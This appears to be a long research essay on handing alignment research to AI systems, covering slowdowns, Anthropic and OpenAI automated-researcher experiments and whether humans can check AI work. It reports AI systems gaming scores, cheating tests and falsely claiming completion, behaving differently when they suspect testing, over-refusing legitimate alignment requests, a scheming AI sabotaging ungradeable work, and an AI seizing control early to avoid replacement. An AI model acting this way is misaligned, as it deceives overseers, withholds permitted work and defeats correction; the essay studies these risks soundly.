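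OpenAI is still working towards AI that improves itself, and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki thinks this is the only way for the company to stay at the frontier, and that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AIs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, since its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more of it. If an AI good enough for defence is much weaker than a superintelligence, a company could build the first and wait before building the second, but it would need to decide in advance where to stop.

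Irving would have preferred governments to slow AI down already. He says any government can strengthen its defences by itself, for instance against hacking or biological weapons. A company about to train a very dangerous model could pause for a few months and move resources from capability to safety, perhaps accepting a safer method that runs two to ten times slower. Several countries could also agree on a longer slowdown. Irving isn't very worried about the economic cost of slowing down, because people have barely begun to use existing models fully and could keep finding new uses for ten years.

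### Whether AIs would slow progress after a handoff

Handing safety research and strategy over to AIs could slow AI progress, although people often expect it to make progress much faster. Like people now, those AIs would have to work out how to align successors more capable than themselves. If they were wise and cared about the outcome, they might refuse to build those successors until they knew how to do it safely.

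Nardo's AIs, for example, would deliberately stay near human level and keep technological growth moderate. In Redwood Research's ten-to-one case, most of the AIs' effort goes into keeping their successors trustworthy. Each doubling in the growth model would then take eleven times as long, so 25 months would become 23 years.

AIs with bad goals might also have a reason to slow down. Greenblatt's interview mentions that an AI might try to take over early because it fears being replaced by a newer model with different preferences. The same fear might lead an AI that couldn't align its successor to avoid building one. Kokotajlo and Erdil's debate covers a related idea, that misalignment itself would slow self-improvement.

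All this depends on whether the AIs can set the pace of AI development. A company could let AIs do its safety research and still order them to train the next model on schedule. A careful group of AIs might also fall behind a rival's less careful ones. If the AIs solved alignment in a month, they would have no further reason to delay the next model.

Extra years after a handoff would help human researchers less than the same years before it. In 23 years, AIs working at 30 times human speed would each do 690 years of work, even if they never became smarter. By then they would know far more about alignment than any person, so humans could stop being useful for technical work early in a very long interval.

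### Competition between companies and states

The main argument against relying on a slowdown is that nobody wants to slow down alone. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies might prefer a slower race, but each fears that the others will take the lead if it slows down. According to Axios, the employees who signed the pacing statement acknowledge that no single company can stop without falling behind.

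The strength of this argument depends on what the companies believe. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each company whatever the others do. But a company that thinks racing will probably end in disaster for everyone would rather slow down, as long as its rivals do too. It then mainly needs a reliable way to check that they have slowed down, which is the kind of tool requested in the statement. A company that thinks the danger is small would still want to cheat.

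A company in the lead can slow down a little without any agreement. If its nearest rival is three months behind, it can spend three months on safety before the rival catches up, but it can do so only once. A longer delay needs rivals to slow down too.

States face the same problem, and they can also steal from each other. Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. In an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he argues that companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the models during an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could not then slow down even if they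 saw their own AIs going wrong.

On this argument, security work done now could add months to the interval later, because a company can wait without losing its lead only if rivals can't copy what it has. People can also do this work without knowing r or the date of AGI.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if the country will need a treaty to make superintelligence go well. Some people oppose a long pause because the institutions needed to enforce it worldwide could become tyrannical. That objection applies much more to a ban lasting decades than to a few months in which two governments inspect each other's largest data centres.

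Irving is more optimistic about coordination than most people who make the argument from competition. He told Reed that fewer than ten people, among them the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could slow AI development if they agreed to. Getting so few people into one room would be fairly easy, but a single refusal could keep the others racing.

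## Which research tasks AI takes over last

AIs won't take over every part of alignment research at the same time, whether the interval lasts months or decades. Human researchers will stay useful longest at the parts AIs learn last. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both measured what their models can do when given research tasks, and the results give some idea of the order so far.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

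Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI more capable than they are. A good method gets the strong model to learn what its teacher is trying to show it, without also learning the teacher's mistakes. Anthropic scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

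PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

W is the weak model's score on a test, S is the strong model's score after the weak model has taught it, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If W is 60 per cent and C is 80 per cent, a method that produces an S of 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days working on four promising methods from earlier research and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over and reached 0.97 after five more days. Each copy could write and run code, read the others' findings on a shared forum, and send a method to a server that returned its score. The copies did 800 hours of research in total, at a cost of about $18,000, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in only about 110 hours.

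The AIs had developed their methods on chat tasks, so Anthropic tested the best two on mathematics and code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at code. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sells, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single early trial with simple scoring, but Anthropic also noticed that the AIs tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they worked with.

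The AIs did much better with a little human direction. Anthropic gave each Claude a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that read a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, all nine Claudes soon settled on similar ideas and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of less than 0.7. But when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the AIs did much worse than when they planned their own work. Left to plan for themselves, they ran small tests of an idea before larger experiments.

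The earlier comparison with 28 safety researchers comes from a larger project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again.

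Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable, and kept one benchmark hidden to check whether the improvement was real.

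Claude found methods that worked on all ten problems. They also improved results on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude's methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while those from six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent.

Claude's lead over the best people is smaller than the difference between 85 and 20 per cent, because the 20 per cent is an average over all the human proposals, while the 85 per cent comes from the best of Claude's many attempts, averaged over several runs. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which suggests that the best human method closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

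The people were also severely handicapped, because each had up to eight hours to think of a method but couldn't see how it scored and improve it. Chen and colleagues collected 30 human ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On three of the seven, every human idea either scored zero or made the model less capable. An untested idea can easily fail on one of the five benchmarks, which is enough for a zero under this scoring rule. Claude had about 150 attempts at each problem, and picking the best of that many noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest between Claude and human researchers.

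Even so, Claude overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five copies for two full days cost about $960 in model use, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by telling Claude where to start. Claude started with an experienced human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose for itself in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. Claude had surveyed published research at the start of every run, so it already had plenty of human ideas to draw on, and 98 per cent of its methods for reducing flattery used one published technique. The experiment shows that one more human idea added little to what Claude could find in the literature.

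In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, about one for every 15,000 in Anthropic's procedure. The test was a small version of the process Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each AI helps align a more capable successor. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, and its released models also have to avoid problems that the benchmarks don't cover.

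In both projects the AIs sometimes tried to game the scoring.

Every problem in these experiments came with a score for Claude to improve. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has one clear measure of success, and each of the ten kinds of misbehavior already had public benchmarks. Someone had to define each misbehavior, for example by deciding that flattery means giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and find several ways to measure it. Having several measures mattered because methods that Claude developed on only one benchmark didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AIs find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

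### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's figures cover the everyday work of a whole research organisation, and most of that work is about making AI more capable. Until June 2026, its AI agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. In October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

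Success rates are more informative than running time, because an agent can run all day and achieve nothing. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, and by October they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents during those months. The rates could have risen even with the same model if researchers learned to avoid hopeless tasks, or they could understate the agents' improvement if researchers became more ambitious.

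The agents could do more with help. OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code to run finished models. Neither job involves choosing a research direction, so some of the work that AIs take over late may be difficult engineering, which people don't usually think of as the most human part of research.

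OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code, but by August the agents were also doing much more monitoring and technical troubleshooting. Fewer people were coming to the regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence that they plan badly, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may not have asked for one. OpenAI's November report has better evidence from interviews, in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

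People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. The company says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep their agents. About a year earlier, managers in Anthropic's alignment teams said in an informal poll that they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of theirs to keep their AI tools. The two surveys covered different companies and different work, so they can't establish a trend. The median OpenAI respondent would still rather lose the agents than half their team, so the agents fall short of the AI Futures Project's "automated coder".

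Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, so a person still gives the instruction. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Choosing and formalising problems

David Africa's essay from March 2026 offers an explanation for this pattern. Africa expects AI to take over a task sooner if:

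- people can check the result cheaply;
- the task is well specified;
- feedback comes quickly;
- there are many examples to train on;
- the task draws on few fields of knowledge.

These properties tend to go together, so Africa sorts research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
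| Open-ended work within one field | Designing a new test for flattery | Much of the experimental work automated by mid-2027 if recent trends continue |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no great change for 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

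Formalisation means turning a vague concern into a precise question. For example, researchers use "persona" to mean the character a model seems to have. They could define it more precisely as a state the model tends to return to after a disturbance, a hidden factor that influences many of its answers, or a cluster of similar patterns inside the model. Each definition leads to different experiments. An AI can easily propose twenty more, but Africa doesn't expect it to judge which one captures what people were worried about.

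Africa thinks formalisation is the main bottleneck in alignment research. By their own account, three of the five research programmes the essay considers haven't found the right precise questions. If so, cheaper experiments make good questions more valuable. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop funding people who mainly run experiments and look for researchers with good taste, whose decisions can direct a lot of AI work.

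The forecast for specified tasks looks somewhat optimistic so far. In October 2026, seven months after the essay, OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks of two to eight hours unless someone helped them. But their success rates had roughly doubled since the spring, and the forecast's twelve months don't end until March 2027. Africa also expected mathematical theory to lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months. That looks doubtful because OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model in October, although it withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over an error, according to The Rundown AI.

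There is less evidence about formalisation. Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin" and asks readers to suggest good benchmarks. The shortage is partly unavoidable, because a benchmark would need an agreed way to score definitions, and if researchers could agree on that, much of the work of formalisation would already be done.

Anthropic's later experiments fit the scheme well. People supplied the formalisation by settling what to measure, and Claude then did excellent work. A human suggestion about method didn't help. Neither experiment tested Claude at formalisation, so it may be better at that than Africa expects.

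Strategic judgement could also matter less than Africa thinks. Joe Carlsmith has suggested that people could check the case for trusting a model by combining several independent lines of evidence. Researchers might then build the case mostly from ordinary experiments and rely little on one person's sense of how everything fits together. Africa accepts that this would make the last category much less important.

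### Whether volume can replace taste

Jan Leike of Anthropic thinks poor research taste may not hold AI researchers back for long. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests that developers could let AIs try a very large number of ideas, including many that a person with good taste would reject, and then filter the results. Developers could also have AIs repeat the most interesting experiments many times, or train them on examples of good research taste.

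Anthropic's April experiment gives this some support. The nine Claudes may have had worse taste than the two people, but they tried far more ideas. Anthropic concludes that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of taste, and that judging results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main obstacle in alignment research.

How well an AI can make up for worse ideas by trying more of them depends on the test used to filter them. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's. The test passes every idea that works and 5 per cent of those that don't. If the researcher tries 100 ideas, 24 pass, and 20 of those work. If the AI tries 1,000 ideas, 69 pass, but only 20 of those work, which is fewer than a third.

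Repeating the test helps if its mistakes are due to chance. Only 5 per cent of the 49 bad ideas would pass a second time, which leaves two or three, and nearly 90 per cent of the remaining ideas would work. The AI has then found as many good ideas as the researcher by running a thousand small experiments. But if the 49 passed because the test measures the wrong thing, they will all pass again. A model that has learned to recognise a test for honesty will look honest however often someone repeats it. Running many experiments can therefore replace taste much more easily in choosing methods than in choosing what to test.

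Leike thinks researchers can make many problems measurable. For example, performance gap recovered (PGR) measures progress on weak-to-strong supervision. For finished models, Anthropic uses automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Where no measure exists, people could write a list of criteria, see how AIs exploit it, and revise it until exploiting it is harder than doing good research. This might work, but people would still be writing and revising the criteria, which is itself formalisation.

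Training AIs to have taste may be harder. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so there are few clear examples, and experts disagree about many of them. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear answers, although it spent much of the year trying. The company didn't know why, but its best guess was that careful reasoning doesn't help much on the tasks for which it had human ratings.

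Leike also points out that decisions about taste take up very little of an alignment researcher's time. If AIs did all the engineering, people could do far more research while still making those decisions themselves. Someone who spends two hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to study could, in principle, direct twenty projects once AIs do the other 38 hours of work on each, and would then spend the whole week on decisions about taste. Africa predicts something close to this, and OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

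A reader who replied to Leike doubted that people can separate judgement from the rest of research so neatly. An AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot, which patterns are worth mentioning, and how to organise the code so that others can follow it. If every task involves dozens of these small judgements, people who hand over the engineering also hand over much of the judgement, and keeping the two hours a week they call "taste" would give them less influence than they thought.

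The objection seems right about current practice, and it makes the later stages of automation look less distinct than in Africa's table. A person who chooses the question but reads only an AI's summary of the answer depends on the AI's taste at every step in between.

AIs may also be getting better at having ideas. In another part of the August project, Claude had to keep proposing methods until an AI judge rated one as new enough. This raised the novelty score of its best method for dealing with flattery from 39 to 64, while human ideas scored 36. An AI judge may reward the wrong kind of novelty, but some of the new methods also worked better. In interviews, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights about training. One researcher had "no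 confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Research taste may turn out to be mostly fast reasoning about possibilities that an AI could search through one by one. Formalisation could also become much easier to automate with a new way to check claims about alignment, such as a tool that quickly works out what a definition predicts and tests those predictions. Either change could happen suddenly, and the 18-month forecast is a guess that assumes neither does.

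### Why capability research may go first

OpenAI's researchers were mostly trying to make models more capable. An AI's ideas for doing that are easy to test, because a training method that raises a model's scores has probably made the model more capable. Lermen argues that this is one reason AIs will automate capability research sooner than alignment research.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score than programming skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best AI solved about 20 per cent when the benchmark appeared in 2024. By early 2026 several solved more than 85 per cent. Developers could see each gain and could reward models directly for solving problems like these.

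Models can also behave differently when they know someone is testing them, which lets them fake good intentions in a way they can't fake a working program. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned in about 1 per cent of transcripts that it might be in a test, but tools that read its internal state found signs of this suspicion in 29 per cent. When researchers suppressed the part of the internal state that represented the suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse. An AI researcher that relied on such tests would overestimate how much its methods had achieved.

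Finally, alignment research raises conceptual questions that capability research can mostly avoid. A developer can make a model better at programming without deciding what programming is for, but an alignment researcher may have to decide what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

Africa also mentions that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude refused too many legitimate requests for help with alignment research. Developers can probably fix this, but until they do, safety training will slow safety research.

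Anthropic's August results weaken the argument about measurement. Lermen names deception and power-seeking as hard to score, but Claude made progress on both within two days, using several benchmarks at once. Its methods also held up in automated audits that it had not trained against. Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested has mattered fairly little so far. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more suspicious of tests, and removing it made the model less suspicious and better behaved.

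But these results concern models whose behavior people can still understand. Leike says current alignment is on "easy mode" for that reason. With a much more capable model, he expects the work to feel like trying to raise a score on a test that researchers can't read and don't fully trust. Capability research has less of this problem, because people can often recognise a correct answer that no person could have found.

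Alignment research could still keep up with capability research. Redwood Research expects a large supply of AI labour to benefit safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers often need many chips to test an idea, while each of Claude's attempts in August needed one chip for half an hour. If chips become the main limit on AI progress, alignment research could speed up more than capability research, but only on problems that small experiments can settle.

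Lorica notes that METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and may not apply to messier work. Some parts of capability research may therefore be as slow to automate as alignment research. For example, a company still has to decide which abilities its next model should have, and whether a promising result on a small model justifies a months-long training run.

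If AI takes over capability research before alignment research, human alignment researchers would stay useful at higher levels of AI ability. For example, the "superhuman AI researcher" in the AI Futures Project's model could be better than every human at improving AI, making human capability researchers obsolete, and still need people to formalise alignment problems.

The same lag would also leave people less time. Suppose AIs can automate capability research at one level of ability but formalisation only at a higher one, and that getting from the first level to the second would take 30 months at the old pace. Once AIs do the capability research, progress might be ten times as fast, so this would take three months. A hundred human alignment researchers would then have 25 person-years, instead of 250, to do the work that AIs can't. AIs could make those years more productive by running the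 experiments, but they couldn't supply the missing judgement.

Lermen worries about this shortage of time. People might also lose control of an AI before AI reaches the second level, which would end the period in which humans are useful even though AIs had never learned to do the remaining work.

Companies can slow capability research when the lag appears, or put more people on alignment beforehand. OpenAI has begun to do the second. EconoTimes reports that staff contributions to safety and alignment there, measured in weeks of work, grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers from other teams, and the aftermath of its security incident in July. If Africa is right, though, much of the benefit will depend on how many of these people can work out which questions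 the agents should answer.

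## Whether humans can check research they could not have done

If AIs take over most alignment research, people will increasingly review work they couldn't have produced. Two roles on Taylor's list depend on how well they can do this. Someone on a red team has to notice that a system is misaligned, or that the evidence for its safety is weak, even if the system is the better researcher. Someone who sets the agenda has to know which recent results are real before deciding what to study next.

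How long people stay useful in setting the research agenda and red-teaming depends on how far their ability to check research exceeds their ability to do it. Suppose a laboratory's AIs report that a new training method stops models from deceiving people. If human reviewers can find out whether this is true, they can stay useful long after they can no longer invent such methods themselves. If they can tell only whether the report is well written, the AIs are in effect setting the agenda, and the red team mostly adds delay.

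### Where checking is easier

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but finding those two factors takes longer. In research, the best case is a formal proof, where every step is written in a language that a computer can check, so readers don't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it. Nobody could carefully read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but a computer can check them. People then only need to make sure that the theorem proved is the one they had in mind.

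A computer can't fully check an argument that a model is safe. The evidence might be 5,000 tests in which the model was honest, and a tool for reading the model's internal state that found no hidden plans. A reviewer can rerun the tests, but no computer can settle whether they resemble the situations where the model could do serious harm, whether the tool would have found a hidden plan, or whether the model could fail in a way nobody has considered. To be confident that nothing is missing, the reviewer may need to know almost as much about how models fail as the AI that wrote the argument.

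It is easier to show that such an argument is wrong, because one serious flaw is enough. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a similar idea to train AI models. Many training methods need a weak supervisor to supply correct answers or grade complete ones, which may be too hard for it. Here, the supervisor only criticises the stronger model's answers, and the stronger model learns from the criticism. The stronger model's results on reasoning and alignment tests kept improving over successive rounds of training. A red team can also help by finding flaws, even if it cannot certify that a model is safe. But if it finds none, that is reassuring only if it would have recognised one.

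Medicine offers some evidence about how well people use advice from an AI that is better than they are. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. This was one trial of a model that is now old, and doctors may have learned to use AI better since. Other studies in the review found that doctors also followed AI advice when they should not have. They became much less accurate when an AI's suggestions were wrong, and bad advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

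### Judging the research and judging how it came about

Reviewers can also judge research by how it was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as distinct from output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors behind it.

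Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager may be good at catching an employee's honest programming errors but unable to find a deliberately hidden bug. The review still works if there are good reasons to think the employee isn't hiding anything.

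When researchers check a colleague's work, they usually know that the colleague is trying to find the truth, so they only have to look for honest mistakes. They may know much less about an AI's motives, in which case they have to examine its work more thoroughly than a person's. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, even when people wrote all of it.

AIs can help people judge the work itself, for example by dividing a hard question into easier ones, arguing opposite sides of it in front of a human judge, or applying written principles that people have agreed on. Carlsmith thinks nobody knows how far these forms of scalable oversight can go. A large team of untrained online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if AIs broke it into small pieces and debated each one. Human physicists might struggle in the same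 way if AIs did string theory at a superhuman level.

When people can't judge a piece of research, they need to know more about the process that produced it. They can study how an AI's behavior carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one and see whether it also does well on level two. Success would be some evidence that training on level two would carry over to level three. People can also use tools that read a model's internal state to find out whether it is trying to give a good answer. A tool that worked well enough could justify trusting research that no person understood.

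A scheming AI could make the behavioral evidence misleading by doing good work on the levels people can grade and sabotaging the rest. People therefore need to detect scheming before they can trust most of the other evidence about the process. Detecting it depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, examines these methods and how they could weaken as AIs become more capable.

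### Automating empirical research first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they mainly check whether a number has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or a hypothesis fits the data, but they can keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics. They can't correct conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, in this way before they have to act on it.

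Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much thought it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but he counts it as normal science because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Much alignment research is also normal science. For example, researchers have shown that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and anyone with the model and the data can repeat the experiment. But a complete case that a future superintelligence will be safe is at least partly conceptual.

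People have a good record of judging normal science and a poor one of settling conceptual disputes, so Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first. People would then use the AIs to run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, and use the best of those methods to automate conceptual research.

An experiment can test a method for judging conceptual work if somebody already knows the right answer. Carlsmith suggests several ways to arrange this:

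- Leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help, although they couldn't evaluate such work by themselves.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether an AI debate helps them do so.
- Train an AI only on data up to a certain date, and have people use it to forecast events that have already happened.
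- Build a simulated civilisation and have people and AIs predict what will happen when it runs.

Suppose that 30 per cent of reviewers find the planted mistakes unaided and 80 per cent find them after a debate. That would be good evidence that debate helps with mistakes of this kind, but weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody understands well enough to plant, since the experiment can't include them.

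Carlsmith argues that people might be able to build an AI that does good conceptual research without first making major conceptual advances, just as they could build an AI that does physics without first doing a great deal of physics themselves. This is his answer to the concern that the plan is circular because it uses AIs to make AI research trustworthy. He is cautiously optimistic about building such an AI, but accepts that someone would still have to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether it was safe.

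A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he underestimated how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. If that is right, AIs that are good at running experiments could still be poor empirical scientists, and people would need to judge difficult concepts earlier in the plan than Carlsmith expects. His plan also aims only at AIs that match the best human researchers, so it could succeed completely without showing that people can check work far above that level. Checking that work might depend on AIs that people had already learned to trust.

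### How honest AIs could mislead their reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this sort of plan is safe, even if none of the AIs are scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they can't specify it clearly. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

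Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, for which there was little evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea because an experiment in 1887 found no sign of the aether and Einstein's theory of 1905 did not need it. A similar correction in alignment research could come too late.

Bowkis and colleagues' two main examples of tasks that people supervise badly are deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable model and combining many results into an overall estimate of risk. Their third example is deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is the agenda-setting role. They expect people to hand over these tasks gradually. At first, AIs run experiments while people interpret the results. Later, AIs invent the research methods and write most of the safety assessments, while people act more like a funding body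 that reviews the results of its grants.

Errors could escape these reviewers in several ways.

The first is a side effect of training AIs on human approval, which also produces slop. Suppose an untrained AI makes 100 mistakes in a long report, and reviewers would notice 50 of them. Training removes 45 of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others. Reviewers now find five mistakes instead of 50, so the AI appears ten times as reliable, but the report still contains the 50 mistakes they can't see.

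Today's failures are often easier to spot. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of attempts. People can catch this because they know the tasks are impossible, but they may not know whether the AI could have answered an open question in alignment.

AIs also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as giving away the purpose of a test in a file name. Reviewers can learn to look for that mistake, but some clues may be too subtle for people to notice. Models can sometimes work out who wrote a text from small features of its style. A model might therefore recognise a test because another AI wrote it, even if a person had read every line and found nothing suspicious.

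Some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. An AI might develop concepts that have no human equivalent, or rely on patterns it found in far more data than anyone could read. Its conclusion could be correct, but people would have to accept it on trust.

The amount of research is a separate problem, because more research means more mistakes, and reviewers who have to work quickly will miss more of them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AIs produce work that experts can't understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. Fewer comments could partly mean better code,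 but the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts.

Mistakes can also spread through the measures researchers use. In Anthropic's experiments, people chose what Claude should improve. If AIs choose the measures as well, a flaw in a measure will affect every later study that tries to improve results on it.

Finally, a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if each study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. The papers may all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, in which case an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

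The effect can be large. Suppose people start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then

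0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times as high as it first appeared. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure. One paper that tested the theory could change it a great deal.

Studies can be connected in many such ways. The AIs that write them may share training data, the people who review them may share biases, and the studies may all use the same methods. The connections can also change. If a new AI learns to influence its own training, every earlier result that depends on it being unable to do so becomes doubtful at once. A laboratory could ask an AI to pick the few papers that matter most. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would depend on that AI's choice.

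Bowkis and colleagues see problems with both of the remedies they propose. If developers train AIs on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, they need a way to tell whether it has. For example, they might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI may learn to predict a flawed measure well. Scalable oversight can divide a hard judgement into smaller ones, but someone still has to judge how much each experiment matters. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

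One proposal for keeping people involved is to have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain as much of the same information as possible. A second AI would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If it succeeded, people could review ten studies instead of ten thousand. Researchers could also test oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but other people can't, to see how much each method helps the non-experts.

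The argument identifies ways review could fail, but it doesn't measure how often it would. It also doesn't imply that human reviewers are useless, since catching a fifth of the serious errors is better than catching none. The danger is that a laboratory will treat their approval as proof that no serious errors remain.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one. It used four games, each with a "Guard" that tries to keep control and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Many AI models played each other, and each model received separate ratings for the two roles.

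The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If Houdini's rating is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

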